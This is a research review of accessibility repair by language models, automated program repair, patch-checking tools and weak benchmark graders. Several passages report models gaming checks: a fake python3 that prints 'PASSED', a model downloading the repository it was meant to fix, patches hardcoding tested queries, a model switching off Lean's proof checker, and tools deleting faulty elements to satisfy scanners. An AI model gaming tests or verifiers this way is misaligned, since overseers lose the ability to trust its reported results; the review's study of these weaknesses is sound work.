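The reduction compares total violations before and after repair, so new violations count against a tool. GUIRepair worked through one violation at a time and left about 3,540, two thirds of which were new. It removed about 87% of the original violations, slightly more than A11YRepair's 84%, but A11YRepair did better overall because it introduced far fewer new ones.

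Giving the model more WCAG guidance didn't always help. On a subset of ten projects, A11YRepair cut violations by 75% with no WCAG text and by 78% when the model could choose to consult it for difficult faults. When the model received WCAG text for every fault, the reduction fell to 59% and new violations rose from 172 to 498. GPT-4o also found fewer accessibility errors when Zhong and colleagues gave it a list of WCAG guidelines.

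Huang and colleagues then let the tool use feedback from the scanner. Running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same ten projects, the tool cut violations by 75.41% in the first round. After two more rounds, the overall reduction was 87.49%, and new violations had fallen from 171 to 55.

The researchers inspected those repairs by hand, checking whether each reported fault was gone and whether the page still looked and worked as intended. They put the repair rate at 88.61%, slightly higher than the scanner's figure. They also found six regressions that the scanner had missed. Five came from contrast repairs that changed the meaning of colours, for instance by altering the colour difference that shows which menu item the pointer is on. The sixth shifted the spacing of a layout.

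In this case, optimising for the scanner produced few fake repairs. The small gap applies only to faults the scanner had reported, since the audit didn't search the pages for other barriers. The researchers also judged their own tool's repairs, and no disabled users took part.

Huang and colleagues also sent patches to open-source projects, choosing one at random for each project. Maintainers merged 61, including patches for the websites of Google, Microsoft and IBM projects, and approved four more. One developer rejected a contrast repair because they preferred the fainter look. The paper doesn't say how many patches were submitted, so the acceptance rate is unknown. A merged patch is good evidence that the maintainers found the code acceptable, but they may not have tried it with a screen reader.

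### When accessibility instructions break features

*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined websites that coding agents built from scratch. The agents, using recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, made a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal. A script then performed tasks on each finished website, such as adding a recipe to the planner, while three scanners tested the pages for accessibility violations. All 90 websites had violations, averaging 80 faulty elements each. None of the agents ran an accessibility check, although nearly half of those with readable reasoning mentioned accessibility.

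The researchers then repeated 24 of the builds with a Skill, a file of instructions that an agent can load when a task needs it. A general Skill covered many kinds of accessibility fault, and another covered only colour contrast and included scripts to measure it. Both included instructions for the agent to check its work after building the website.

Huq and colleagues gave each website an accessibility score out of 100, based on the scanners' results:

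```
100 × (1 − (share of elements with a violation + share of criteria violated) / 2)
```

The share of criteria refers to the WCAG criteria that the three scanners can test. For functional correctness, the researchers used the percentage of scripted tests that the website passed. The table shows the average changes:

| Website | Accessibility score, general Skill | Functional correctness, general Skill | Functional correctness, contrast Skill |
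|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | −0.65 | −13.97 | −2.21 |
| Meal planner | +7.18 | −30.56 | +2.08 |
| Travel journal | +5.67 | −12.50 | −9.38 |
| All 24 | +4.07 | −19.01 | −3.17 |

With the general Skill, the meal planners' accessibility score rose the most, but they also lost the most function, dropping from 93% of functional tests passed to 62.5%. Two software engineering students tested nine of the study's websites by hand, and their agreed results matched the automated ones in 126 of 129 cases, so the automated tests seem reliable.

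The cause of the drop is uncertain. Agents built each website with a Skill from scratch, and they can produce quite different websites from the same instructions. When Huq and colleagues built the same website three times, the best and worst functional scores differed by 7 points on average. That variation is unlikely to explain an average drop of 19 points across 24 pairs.

The contrast Skill raised the accessibility score by 4.50 points, slightly more than the general Skill did, with a much smaller loss of function. This may be because it gave the agent a narrow task and a way to measure the result. Agents ran an accessibility check in 19 of the 24 builds with the contrast Skill, but in only 11 of the 24 with the general one. In the other 13, they had advice about accessibility but didn't test whether their changes worked.

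The general Skill also led some agents to replace short labels with more descriptive ones that left out the words on the screen, as in the icon example. Such a label may help someone using a screen reader but make the button harder to operate by voice. Huq and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study, *Human or LLM?* (2025), in which models asked for accessible code used more ARIA and made more mistakes with it. That study still found that models often write more accessible code than human developers do.

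### What three blind testers found

Huq and colleagues also asked three blind people to try six of the websites. For each type of website, the testers did the same tasks on a version built without a Skill and on one built with the general Skill. The researchers chose from the builds with the highest accessibility scores. The table adds up the issues that the three testers reported:

| Website | Issues without the Skill | Issues with the Skill | Elements the scanners flagged without the Skill |
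|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Meal planner | 22 | 20 | 15 |
| Travel journal | 7 | 6 | 25 |

Each tester's issue counts were compared for each pair of websites, making nine comparisons. The version with the Skill had fewer issues in five, the same number in three and more in one. The total was 38 without the Skill and 32 with it, which is mildly encouraging. But testers did the same tasks twice, which may have made the second version easier to use, and the counts don't measure how serious each issue was or whether the tester finished the task.

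The scanners' counts were a poor guide to what the testers reported. The travel journal had the most flagged elements but the fewest reported issues. Low contrast may explain this, since it was by far the most common violation in the study and makes no difference to someone who can't see the screen.

Better contrast could also explain why a clear gain in the score led to only a modest change for blind people. Because the score averages two shares, a gain of 4.07 points means their sum fell by about 8.1 percentage points. With the general Skill, the share of elements with low contrast fell by 7.9 points, enough to account for nearly all the gain. That is an improvement for people with low vision, but the study included no low-vision testers who might have confirmed it.

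### Repairing what labels mean

A model may be able to replace an uninformative label with a useful one if it can see what the label describes. *AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) tested this with a tool that gives the model the faulty code, the relevant guideline and, where necessary, the picture. If the model's first repair still has a fault, the tool prompts it once more with a description of the problem, then keeps the version with the lowest violation score.

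With OpenAI's GPT-4, AccessGuru fixed 204 of 250 faults in code and layout, such as missing labels and low contrast. It also tried to repair 55 faults of meaning, in one case replacing the alt text "image" with a description of a woman reading the label on a vitamin box in a pharmacy. Two people with five years' experience in web development and accessibility judged that 53 of the 55 repairs had solved the problem.

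That result is much stronger evidence than a scanner pass, since `alt="image"` already passes axe-core. But the four experts in Calò and colleagues' study agreed only weakly on which labels were adequate, so two other annotators might have accepted fewer repairs. Fathallah and colleagues didn't ask screen reader users to try the repairs.

Three developers also wrote their own repairs for the same 55 faults, and a language model measured how close AccessGuru's text was to theirs in meaning. The average similarity was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was only 0.68 for vague links, probably because the tool couldn't open the linked files. For example, a "Click here" link to `rep123.pdf` doesn't show that the file is a quarterly report.

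Similarity to a developer's text is also only a rough measure of how useful a description is. Fathallah and colleagues illustrate the similarity score by comparing a description of a golden retriever playing with a ball in a grassy park with one of a dog fetching a ball in a green field. The score is only 0.60, although both could describe the same photograph well. A description could also closely resemble a developer's but get an important detail wrong.

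Some of the other methods in the comparison removed faulty elements instead of repairing them. Given sixteen elements, they might return only nine. Deleting faulty elements reduces the number of faults a scanner finds, much as Kali's deletions satisfied test suites. Fathallah and colleagues inspected the output by hand and counted a repair as failed if required elements were missing, so these deletions didn't improve the methods' scores. They report that AccessGuru, which tells the model to mark where its code begins and ends, didn't have this problem.

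AccessGuru may still have less obvious side effects. In one of the paper's examples, the model gives an unlabelled button a good name but also changes its class from `subscribe-button` to `subscribe`. Websites often use an element's class to set its appearance or attach a script, so on a real page the button could lose its styling or stop working. A scan of its label wouldn't detect the problem.

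The tool also repairs each fault separately and doesn't reassemble the corrected pieces into a complete page, so its results can't show how often repairs would conflict, as they did with the three icons.

### Rewarding accessible code in training

Developers can also include accessibility in the reward when they train a model to write interfaces. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a reward that combines a judge's quality score with automatic accessibility checks. For an interface that displays properly and reaches the quality judge, the paper's examples fit this formula:

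```
reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × quality × accessibility
```

The quality score ranges from 0 to 1, and the accessibility value from 0.5 to 1. An interface with perfect quality and the worst accessibility value earns 0.6, the same as one with a quality score of 0.5 and no accessibility penalty. A model can therefore make up for poor accessibility by doing better on whatever else the judge scores.

An earlier, stricter version of the reward gave nothing to an interface that failed even one check. This prevented such a trade-off, but an interface with one small fault scored the same as one that didn't work at all, so the model got no credit for partial progress.

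The reward also includes a rough test for low content, but an interface can have plenty of text and still be uninformative. A model could label a button "interactive element on this page", which names the button without telling the user what it does. Researchers would have to read a sample of the labels or ask people to use the interfaces to find out whether training had produced labels like this.

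### Rebuilding a page for screen readers

Yu, Ryskeldiev and colleagues (2025) began the study reported in *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* by asking six screen reader users what made shopping websites difficult. Participants complained that some shops made every product category a heading, so users navigating by heading had to go through a long list before reaching the products. Other shops didn't mark product names as headings.

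The researchers then built a browser extension that uses GPT-4o to change a page in one of two ways. The full rewrite regenerates the page's HTML and can reorder its sections, even if this changes the visual design. The lighter version corrects headings and labels but keeps the layout. Like an overlay, the extension edits pages in the browser, but Yu and colleagues present it as a prototype of a tool developers could use on their own websites.

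Fifteen screen reader users tried the original and both new versions of Mercari, an online marketplace, in varying order. They explored the home page, searched for a blender and read about a product. Thirteen preferred the full rewrite, one preferred the lighter version, and one liked both equally.

The researchers also measured how long people took to find the product description. Their test statistic was the highest possible for 15 people and three versions. That happens only if the versions rank in the same order for every participant, so everyone must have been fastest with the full rewrite and slowest with the original page.

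Participants liked that the product name and details came before the purchase options, and that a new heading introduced those options. It would have been hard to tell from scanner results how much these changes would matter. On Mercari's product page, Lighthouse reported six problems in the original, one in the full rewrite and two in the lighter version. On the search results page, it reported one problem in each new version.

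This is the best evidence that a language model's changes can make a page easier to use, though it comes from one website and nobody had to complete a purchase. The ratings are less reliable than the preferences. The reported average for the lighter version, 4.57 out of 5, is impossible with whole-number ratings from 15 people but possible with seven. The paper's introduction also mentions seven participants, so the averages may come from only part of the group.

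A full rewrite can also lose or change information. In early tests, the model sometimes left out product links, so the researchers added a program to put them back. The extension displays a rewritten page only if its text is at least 90% similar to the original. On a long page, a wrong price would barely lower the similarity score, but it could matter a lot to the buyer. Participants thought the three versions had much the same content, though they would probably have noticed a missing section more easily than a changed number.

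### Why the results differ

Some of the differences come from what the researchers counted. Oyelayo and colleagues' 80.2% is the share of pages with any improvement, while Huang and colleagues' 76.8% is the reduction in violations. Oyelayo and colleagues' closest equivalent figure is a reduction of about 58%, from 3.98 violations per page to 1.68.

Even those two figures aren't directly comparable. The 3.98 violations per page seem to be broken rules rather than faulty elements, because axe-core found 3,794 elements outside landmarks, and that problem alone averages far more than four per page. If a model adds alt text to nine of ten images, the page still breaks the rule and the count doesn't change. IBM's scanner reported about 60 violations per page in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, and A11YRepair still left an average of 14.

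The effect of further attempts depended on the tool and on how the researchers measured success:

| Study | Feedback to the model | First attempt | After further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyelayo and colleagues | General messages about failed checks | 25.7% of pages free of violations | 23.7% |
| Fathallah and colleagues | An explanation of the remaining fault | Violation score down by 72% | Down by 84% |
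| Huang and colleagues | The results of a new scan | Violations down by 75% | Down by 87% |

The two tools that improved gave the model more specific feedback, but they also gave it more information to begin with. AccessGuru looks up the colours a browser displays, and A11YRepair uses screenshots and the project's source files. Oyelayo and colleagues removed style and script elements from each page before the model saw it, which would have made contrast and interactive features harder to repair. The studies also used different models and pages, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference came from the feedback.

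The side effects that researchers found depended partly on how much the model could change and partly on what they tested. A11YRepair made small edits to finished projects, whereas Huq and colleagues' agents were still responsible for the whole website. However, only Huq and colleagues ran a full set of functional tests. A11YRepair's automatic check would reject a page that failed to display, but it could miss a button that no longer worked. The researchers later inspected only ten of the 60 projects by hand.

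Yu and colleagues started from what screen reader users found difficult, and their most successful version rearranged the page to suit those users. Oyelayo and colleagues' structural check counts such rearrangement as a fault, so it might well have rejected this version, which 13 of the 15 participants preferred.

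## Can stronger tests and patch-checking tools catch wrong fixes?

A test suite that accepts wrong patches needs more inputs, stricter oracles, or both. Software can generate thousands of new inputs but can rarely determine how the program should handle them. Researchers have tried looking only for crashes, judging a patch by its code, checking new tests against the reference fix, and proving that the code meets a written specification. Using the reference fix has given the best results, but a developer with an unfixed bug doesn't have one.

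### Tests generated from the buggy program

EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, calls a program's functions with many inputs, records the results and turns each result into a test. If a later change alters the program's behaviour, some of these tests fail. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, explain why this causes trouble when the program already has a bug. Their example, rewritten here in Python, is a calculator that subtracts instead of adding when the first number is 10:

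```
def add(x, y):
    if x == 10:
        return x - y
    return x + y
```

The generator records 10 for the inputs 5 and 5, which makes a good test. For 10 and 8 it records 2, which is wrong, so a correct patch fails that test. The generator can't distinguish the good test from the bad one. Its tests can catch a patch that breaks working code, but they can't show that a patch has fixed the bug.

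Yu and colleagues tried two ways of using such tests cautiously. For jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, they collected all the passing patches it found in two hours and kept the one that failed the fewest generated tests. For Nopol, they added the generated tests one at a time and dropped any test that left Nopol unable to find a patch. A test that passes only when the bug is present should conflict with the developers' tests and so be dropped. If the developers' tests are weak, though, there may be no conflict, and the bad test may be kept.

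They ran both methods on 224 bugs from Defects4J, usually with 30 random seeds per bug. On its own, jGenProg produced passing patches for 27 bugs, and 5 were correct. Adding the generated tests changed the outcome in 615 of 810 runs but never produced a correct patch for the other 22 bugs. For the five bugs with correct patches, jGenProg returned a correct patch in only 91 of 150 runs once the tests were added. In one case, a wrong patch was chosen because it changed the program's behaviour so little that it passed all the generated tests.

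Nopol did slightly better. It kept its three correct patches, and one of its 39 wrong patches became correct in 21 of 30 runs. The bug was a condition that should have accepted only products greater than zero but also accepted zero. Nopol's first patch put this condition inside another that required a negative product, so the code could never run. With the generated tests, the outer condition required a nonzero product, which has the same effect as the human fix. The method took more than an hour for a third of the bugs, and about 24 hours for one.

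### Looking for crashes

A crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program should have output. Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, used this in a tool called Opad, which checks patches for C programs:

1. A fuzzer, a program that makes random changes to inputs, starts from the developers' tests and keeps the changed inputs that reach new parts of the code.
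2. Opad runs the buggy program and the patched program on the old and new inputs.
3. It looks for crashes and for memory errors, such as reading memory that the program has already released.
4. It rejects the patch if the patched program crashes where the buggy one didn't, or makes more memory errors on the same input.

The comparison in the last step prevents Opad from rejecting a correct patch just because the program has other, unrelated bugs.

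Yang and colleagues tested Opad on patches for 45 bugs from the benchmark used for GenProg. Opad rejected 321 of the 427 overfitting patches, or 75%. But 248 of those 321 were for a single bug in libtiff, mostly patches that SPR produced one after another as Opad kept rejecting them. Excluding that bug, it rejected 73 of 179, or 41%.

Opad also rejected three correct patches. In one case, a bug made the original program stop early. The patched program ran further and crashed on an outdated check elsewhere, so Opad rejected the patch. The crash revealed a second bug, which libtiff's developers then fixed.

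Rejecting wrong patches is most useful if the repair tool then finds a correct one. Yang and colleagues report that Opad raised the number of bugs SPR fixed correctly from 11 to 12. For the extra bug, SPR's early patches had switched off a routine that handles malformed images. The fuzzer produced malformed images, the patched programs crashed, and Opad rejected 13 wrong patches before SPR reached the correct one. However, SPR reached 12 correct fixes only when Opad checked just for crashes. With the memory checks added, Opad rejected the correct patches for two other bugs, and the paper's detailed results give SPR 10 correct fixes, one fewer than without Opad.

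For 36 of the 45 bugs, Yang and colleagues also found no generated input that exercised the bug. And a crash check can't catch a patch that behaves wrongly without crashing, such as `return 29` for February or jKali's chart method that draws nothing.

### Judging the patch itself

Other tools estimate whether a passing patch is correct without knowing the right output. Researchers call this patch-correctness assessment, and the tools use three main methods:

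- Static tools read the patch without running it. They look for suspicious patterns, such as code that differs a lot from the original or from what programmers usually write.
- Dynamic tools run the patched program on extra tests and compare its behaviour with the original's. They assume that a correct patch changes little apart from the bug.
- Learned tools use a model trained on patches that people have labelled correct or wrong, or ask a language model for a verdict.

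Earlier evaluations often combined patches from unrelated experiments, and some added human fixes to get more correct examples. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) wanted the mix of patches that a developer would get. Their first set had 819 patches, 16% of them correct, from ten older repair tools that had run for the same length of time on the same kind of machine. Their second set had 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, 37% of them correct. They tried six assessment tools, two for each method, but left one static tool out of the main comparison because it crashed on about half of the first set.

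The remaining tools tended to accept too many wrong patches or reject too many correct ones. On the first set, the dynamic tool Invalidator kept 92% of the correct patches but rejected only 35% of the wrong ones. LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model, rejected 87% of the wrong patches but also 55% of the correct ones.

As a baseline, Williams and colleagues calculated how many patches a developer would have to read if she picked them at random. If K of a bug's N patches are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch among n is:

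```
1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)
```

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10 patches, 2 of them correct, she has to read 8 to be at least 95% sure of finding a correct one. If a tool keeps both correct patches and three wrong ones, she has to read at most four.

The table compares the tools with this baseline. The averages cover all 45 bugs that had a correct patch, and the last column covers the 29 that also had a wrong patch.

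| Tool | Method | Seconds per patch | Average patches to read | Bugs where the tool beat random reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness tool | Static | 7 | 8.5 | 13 of 29 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Learned | 8 | 10.4 | 11 of 29 |
| Invalidator | Dynamic | 186 | 8.6 | 8 of 29 |
| Classifier trained on labelled patches | Learned | 0.9 | 11.3 | 7 of 29 |
| FixCheck | Dynamic | 70 | 11.3 | 2 of 29 |
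| Random reading, 95% sure | None | 0 | 9.0 | |

Williams and colleagues report that random reading matched or beat the tools on 71% to 96% of the bugs. Those percentages make the tools look worse than they are. They include 16 bugs for which every patch was correct, so random reading needed only one patch and even a perfect tool could only tie. The scoring is also harsh, because it assumes the developer reads every wrong patch a tool accepts before any correct one. For one bug with 8 correct and 21 wrong patches, Invalidator accepted all 21 wrong ones and scored 22, while random reading scored 8. If Invalidator also accepted the 8 correct ones, using it was the same as using no tool.

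Even so, the tools were unreliable. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs, and the trained classifier did the same for 29. On RepairLLaMA's patches, no tool did significantly better than chance on a measure that covers all four kinds of right and wrong verdict. The naturalness tool rejected only 23% of RepairLLaMA's wrong patches, compared with 49% of those in the first set. Williams and colleagues suggest that code from a language model looks natural even when it is wrong.

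A coding agent usually submits one patch, so a developer needs a verdict on that patch more than a shorter list of patches to review. Suppose 90% of an agent's passing patches are correct, and LLM4PatchCorrect performs as it did on RepairLLaMA's patches, where it kept 37% of the correct ones and rejected 77% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 passing patches, it would accept about 33 correct and 2 wrong. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 90% to 94%, but the tool would reject 57 correct patches. LLM4PatchCorrect runs on StarCoder-7B, a small model by current standards, and a newer model might judge patches much better. Williams and colleagues also suggest combining dynamic and learned tools, because the two kinds make different mistakes, but the researchers didn't test a combination.

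### Tests checked against a reference fix

If a reference fix exists, a repair tool can run each new test on it. Rajan did this for SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests had accepted wrong patches:

1. A language model writes tests that are meant to fail on a particular wrong patch.
2. The tool runs each test on the reference fix and discards it if the reference fix fails.
3. A model acting as a judge reads the remaining tests and decides whether each one would block the wrong patch.

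Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed in the second step, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Some had simple mistakes, such as importing a file from the wrong place. One expected the opposite of what the function's documentation describes. Adding such tests to the suite would have made correct fixes fail.

The judge was unreliable even after this filter. Rajan also ran the tests on the wrong patches and could check 42 of the judge's predictions that a test would block a wrong patch. Sixteen of them (38%) were incorrect, because the test passed on both the wrong patch and the reference fix. In a run without the filter, the judge rated 7 of 8 weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

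Replacing the judge's opinion with a second run fixes this problem. A test then counts only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it, as in TestJack. With that rule, Rajan's full procedure produced a working test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes confirmed in SWE-smith's training data.

Each of these tests blocks at least one known wrong patch, but there may be many other wrong patches. On DeepSWE, Rajan ran the new tests for eight tasks on all 437 passing patches from the public leaderboard. The tests rejected the 12 patches already confirmed as wrong and 19 more that nobody had reviewed. Those 19 may also be wrong, or they may be correct fixes that differ from the reference in a detail the tests happen to check.

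Rajan also looked for weak graders by corrupting correct answers. For 40 scientific tasks, a script spoiled the reference solution's output in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling the rows, and ran the result through the task's own grader. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted results in which every location was missing. A model trying to cheat had not exposed any of these five graders, and the method needs no language model.

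All of this works for benchmarks and training data, where somebody has already fixed the bug. A live bug has no fix yet, so the tool can't run the step that removed more than half of the generated tests. Rajan cites the SWEPatchTest benchmark, in which only 9.21% of the test suites written by language models accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones. Somebody who knows the project still has to decide what a new test should expect.

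### Repairing a benchmark by hand

Expert review of a benchmark can take hundreds of hours. To produce SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. That figure may leave out an earlier round in which engineers revised 387 tasks, so the total was probably higher.

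When an engineer changed a task's instructions, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, had to solve it from the new text. The change went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Most of the problems were with the grading setup or with tests that demanded something the instructions didn't mention:

| Main problem | Repaired | Removed |
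|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading setup | 228 | 19 |
| Test requires something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Of the 34 tasks with weak tests, the engineers repaired only one and removed the rest, because writing new tests wasn't part of their job. In one of the removed tasks, the tests covered only the error handling of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

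Dan and colleagues also made it harder to cheat the grading. Originally, an agent could replace the `python3` program with a script that prints "PASSED" and get full marks without changing any source code. The new version applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project before running the tests, and it blocks internet access except to the model. In 25 of 642 runs with the network open, Claude Opus 5 had downloaded the repository it was supposed to repair.

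None of this guarantees that the remaining tests are strong. In Rajan's sample of 100 tasks from the new version, the tests for 23 still accepted a wrong patch. Rajan found these by telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 to cheat, giving it one attempt before it saw the tests and one after. One of the model's patches was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments the tests tried. For another 35 tasks, the model wrote a patch that passed, but Rajan couldn't determine whether it was wrong.

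For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan's procedure then produced a test that blocked the wrong patch. A benchmark team could combine the two approaches, with engineers correcting the instructions and a model searching for gaps in the tests. They would have to repeat the search as models improve, since a stronger model finds more gaps in the same tests.

### Proofs and the gap between specification and intent

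A formal proof covers every input, including untested ones. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes a specification of what a function must do, and the verifier checks that the code always meets it. *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) describes a repair loop that uses the verifier in place of a test suite. A model proposes changes to each suspicious line, and the loop stops at the first patch that Dafny can verify.

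But the loop assumes that the specification is correct. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that verifiers can check a specification but can't supply one, and *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) calls the difference between what users want and what the specification requires the "intent-specification gap". In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a specification for sorting a list. It requires the output to be in increasing order but not to contain the original items, so a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

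In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of gap matters. They first reproduced an existing system in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes Dafny programs for the HumanEval exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no `ensures` clause, the part of a Dafny specification that describes a function's result. For those programs, Dafny had checked such things as whether they would finish, but had proved no general statement about their answers.

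The researchers' own system requires an `ensures` clause that refers to a separate specification. Such a specification can still be too weak, as in this simplified example of a function that should return the largest number in a list:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums, result) { result >= 0 }

method Max(nums) returns (result)
    ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{ result := 0; }
```

The proof is valid, but the function returns 0 for every list, including 5, 3, 7. When Vempaty and colleagues ran hidden tests on their system's verified programs, 11.48% failed on one set of Rust exercises and 14.82% on a harder set. They treat these failures as a rough sign of specifications that didn't capture what the program was meant to do, since mistakes in the hidden tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also cause them. Proofs were also hard to get, and only 7.79% of attempts on the harder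 set succeeded from start to finish.

If a model writes the specification after reading buggy code, it can copy the bug, much as EvoSuite did with the calculator. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 C programs from programming contests, including 903 incorrect programs. They gave models each program and its task description, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. Some wrong programs then passed verification because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or described the faulty behaviour as intended. More elaborate prompts didn't fully solve the problem. The formal specifications were also worse at predicting whether a program was correct than a model's reasoning about the code in ordinary language.

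A repair model can also exploit a verifier. *DafnyPro* (2026) notes that models asked only to add the annotations needed for a proof sometimes change the program's logic instead, so its system rejects any change to the original code. In one of Rajan's attacks, a model got a false pass on a task in the proof language Lean by switching off the part of the checker that makes proofs trustworthy. Developers therefore have to protect the specification and the proof checker from editing, as they would a test file.

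Amster and colleagues designed a tool, claimcheck, to detect specifications that don't match the user's request. One model translates the specification into plain English without access to the request, since otherwise it might describe what the user wanted instead of what the specification requires. A second model then compares the translation with the request. In one example, the user wants to remove the first item from a list, but the translation describes a function that returns everything except the last item.

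The researchers tested Claimcheck on Dafny specifications for textbook programs, about half of them with a deliberate mismatch. Every mismatched example passed Dafny's verifier. Claimcheck caught 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged about 8% of the sound specifications. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for a single model that was given the request and the specification together. Most of that advantage may disappear with better models. In a variant where the judge was also given the specification, the strongest judge did about as well in a single step when given the same guidance on what to look for.

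Unlike Rajan's procedure, claimcheck doesn't need a reference fix, so a developer could use it on a live bug, but it needs a clear written request. If an issue report doesn't cover a case, the developer can still read the plain-English translation and decide whether the specification describes what she wants.

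## Can an interface repair be verified before users meet it?

A browser can apply a change to a page, measure the result and undo the change, so a repair tool can test each edit before users see it. The measurements can come from fixed rules, a model that evaluates the page, or people with disabilities who try to use it.

### Restyling twenty websites without a check

Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026), in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, built a Chrome extension that restyles whatever page its user is visiting. The user installs it, so unlike an overlay it needs no cooperation from the site's owner. It also has access to everything the user browses. For privacy, the researchers ran the language model on the user's own computer, which limited them to small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The extension works like this:

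1. Collect the page's CSS, the rules that set its colours, fonts and layout.
2. Rank the rules by how much of the page they are likely to affect, and keep about 20,000 characters of them.
3. Ask the model for extra CSS that improves 18 properties, such as contrast, text size and the outline that shows keyboard users where they are.
4. Add the new CSS on top of the site's own. Removing it restores the original page.

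The researchers tried six models on the home pages of 20 live websites. Ten were commercial sites with obvious faults, including Ryanair and Booking.com. The other ten, including GOV.UK and Wikipedia, were already accessible and were used to check whether the models did harm, since a good tool should change them very little. One evaluator counted the violations of the 18 properties before and after each change.

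One model, StarCoder2, never produced usable CSS. The other five gave these results in 100 trials:

| Change in violations | Sites with obvious faults | Accessible sites | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| More | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| No net change | 34 | 22 | 56 |

The changes were small. No trial removed more than two violations, and the worst added four to an accessible site. No statistical test showed a significant effect in either direction, but with ten sites per model in each group, only a very large effect would have been detectable. The scoring also relied on one person's judgement, and some live pages may have changed between the two counts. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but pages got worse almost as often as they got better, so the tool isn't ready to run unsupervised.

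### Why the edits went wrong

The models received the text of the style rules but no picture of the page. Suppose a site has pale grey text on a white background, and a model adds this rule:

```
p { color: #333333; }
```

The new dark grey has a contrast ratio of 12.6 against white, well above WCAG's minimum of 4.5. But the site also has a nearly black footer (`#202124`), whose paragraphs inherit white text. The new rule makes that text dark grey too, so its contrast drops from about 16 to 1.3. To avoid this, the model would need information about which text appears on which background. It may not have received the footer's rules, because the extension discards whatever doesn't fit.

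The results match this explanation. Most improvements were to font size and line height, where one rule can safely cover a whole page. Contrast and similar properties got worse about as often as they got better. Layout problems, such as text that doesn't fit a narrow screen, hardly ever improved. Wanscher and colleagues suggest that accessible sites had more regressions because they had more working parts to break, but the difference in regressions could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

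Larger models that can process screenshots would probably do better, but they could still make mistakes, so the researchers also built a way to test each change.

### A loop that keeps only measured improvements

The extension's successor is a loop that audits the page before and after every change:

```
before = audit(page)
repeat up to 3 times:
    css = ask_model(page, feedback)
    if css is valid:
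        apply css to the page
        after = audit(page)
        if after has fewer violations than before
           and no new type of violation:
            keep css and stop
        remove css
    feedback = the checks that failed
```

The auditor has seven checks. Two are axe-core rules, for low contrast and for links that differ from the surrounding text only in colour. The other five measure the page as the browser displays it, to detect tiny text, cramped lines, missing focus outlines, touch targets under 24 pixels, and content too wide for a 320-pixel screen.

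To validate the loop, the researchers made 42 test pages in English, Danish and German. They planted 57 violations in 30 of the pages and left 12 clean. The auditor found all 57 and raised no false alarms. The researchers then replaced the model in the loop with simple programs. One always wrote harmful CSS, and the loop rejected all 126 of its attempts, three for each page, and restored every page exactly. Another supplied the right fix each time, and the loop accepted fixes that fully repaired all 30 faulty pages.

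This is good evidence that the software follows its own rule. It doesn't show how many faults the auditor would find on a real website, because the researchers designed the auditor's checks for the kinds of fault they planted. They also had not yet tested the loop with a real model, so its success rate with one is unknown. If a model's edits rarely pass, the loop will protect users from harm but repair very little.

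The loop that Wanscher and colleagues describe keeps a change only if it lowers the total number of violations that the seven checks report and introduces no new type. They say this makes regression on the automated checks impossible by construction, but an individual element can still get worse. Suppose ten captions on a page have low contrast, and a change fixes nine of them but makes the "Pay" button unreadable. The total falls from ten to two, and both remaining violations are for low contrast, so the loop keeps the change. Comparing the results element by element, and rejecting any change that makes a passing element fail, would prevent this.

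Hiding the faulty captions, the same trick as Kali's deletions, would also lower the count, and none of the seven checks tests whether content is still visible. The researchers recommend that people spot-check accepted repairs, since regressions outside the auditor's rules can still get through.

The loop also rejects some good repairs because it discards any change that doesn't lower the count. It would reject better alt text or a more sensible reading order unless the same edit also fixed something the auditor measures.

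### Judges that read a page and judges that use it

Fixed rules can't determine whether a page looks right or its forms work, so the Qwen Team used other models as judges when training models to build web pages. *The Verification Horizon* describes a static judge that scored a page's source code and screenshots against a checklist averaging 26 items.

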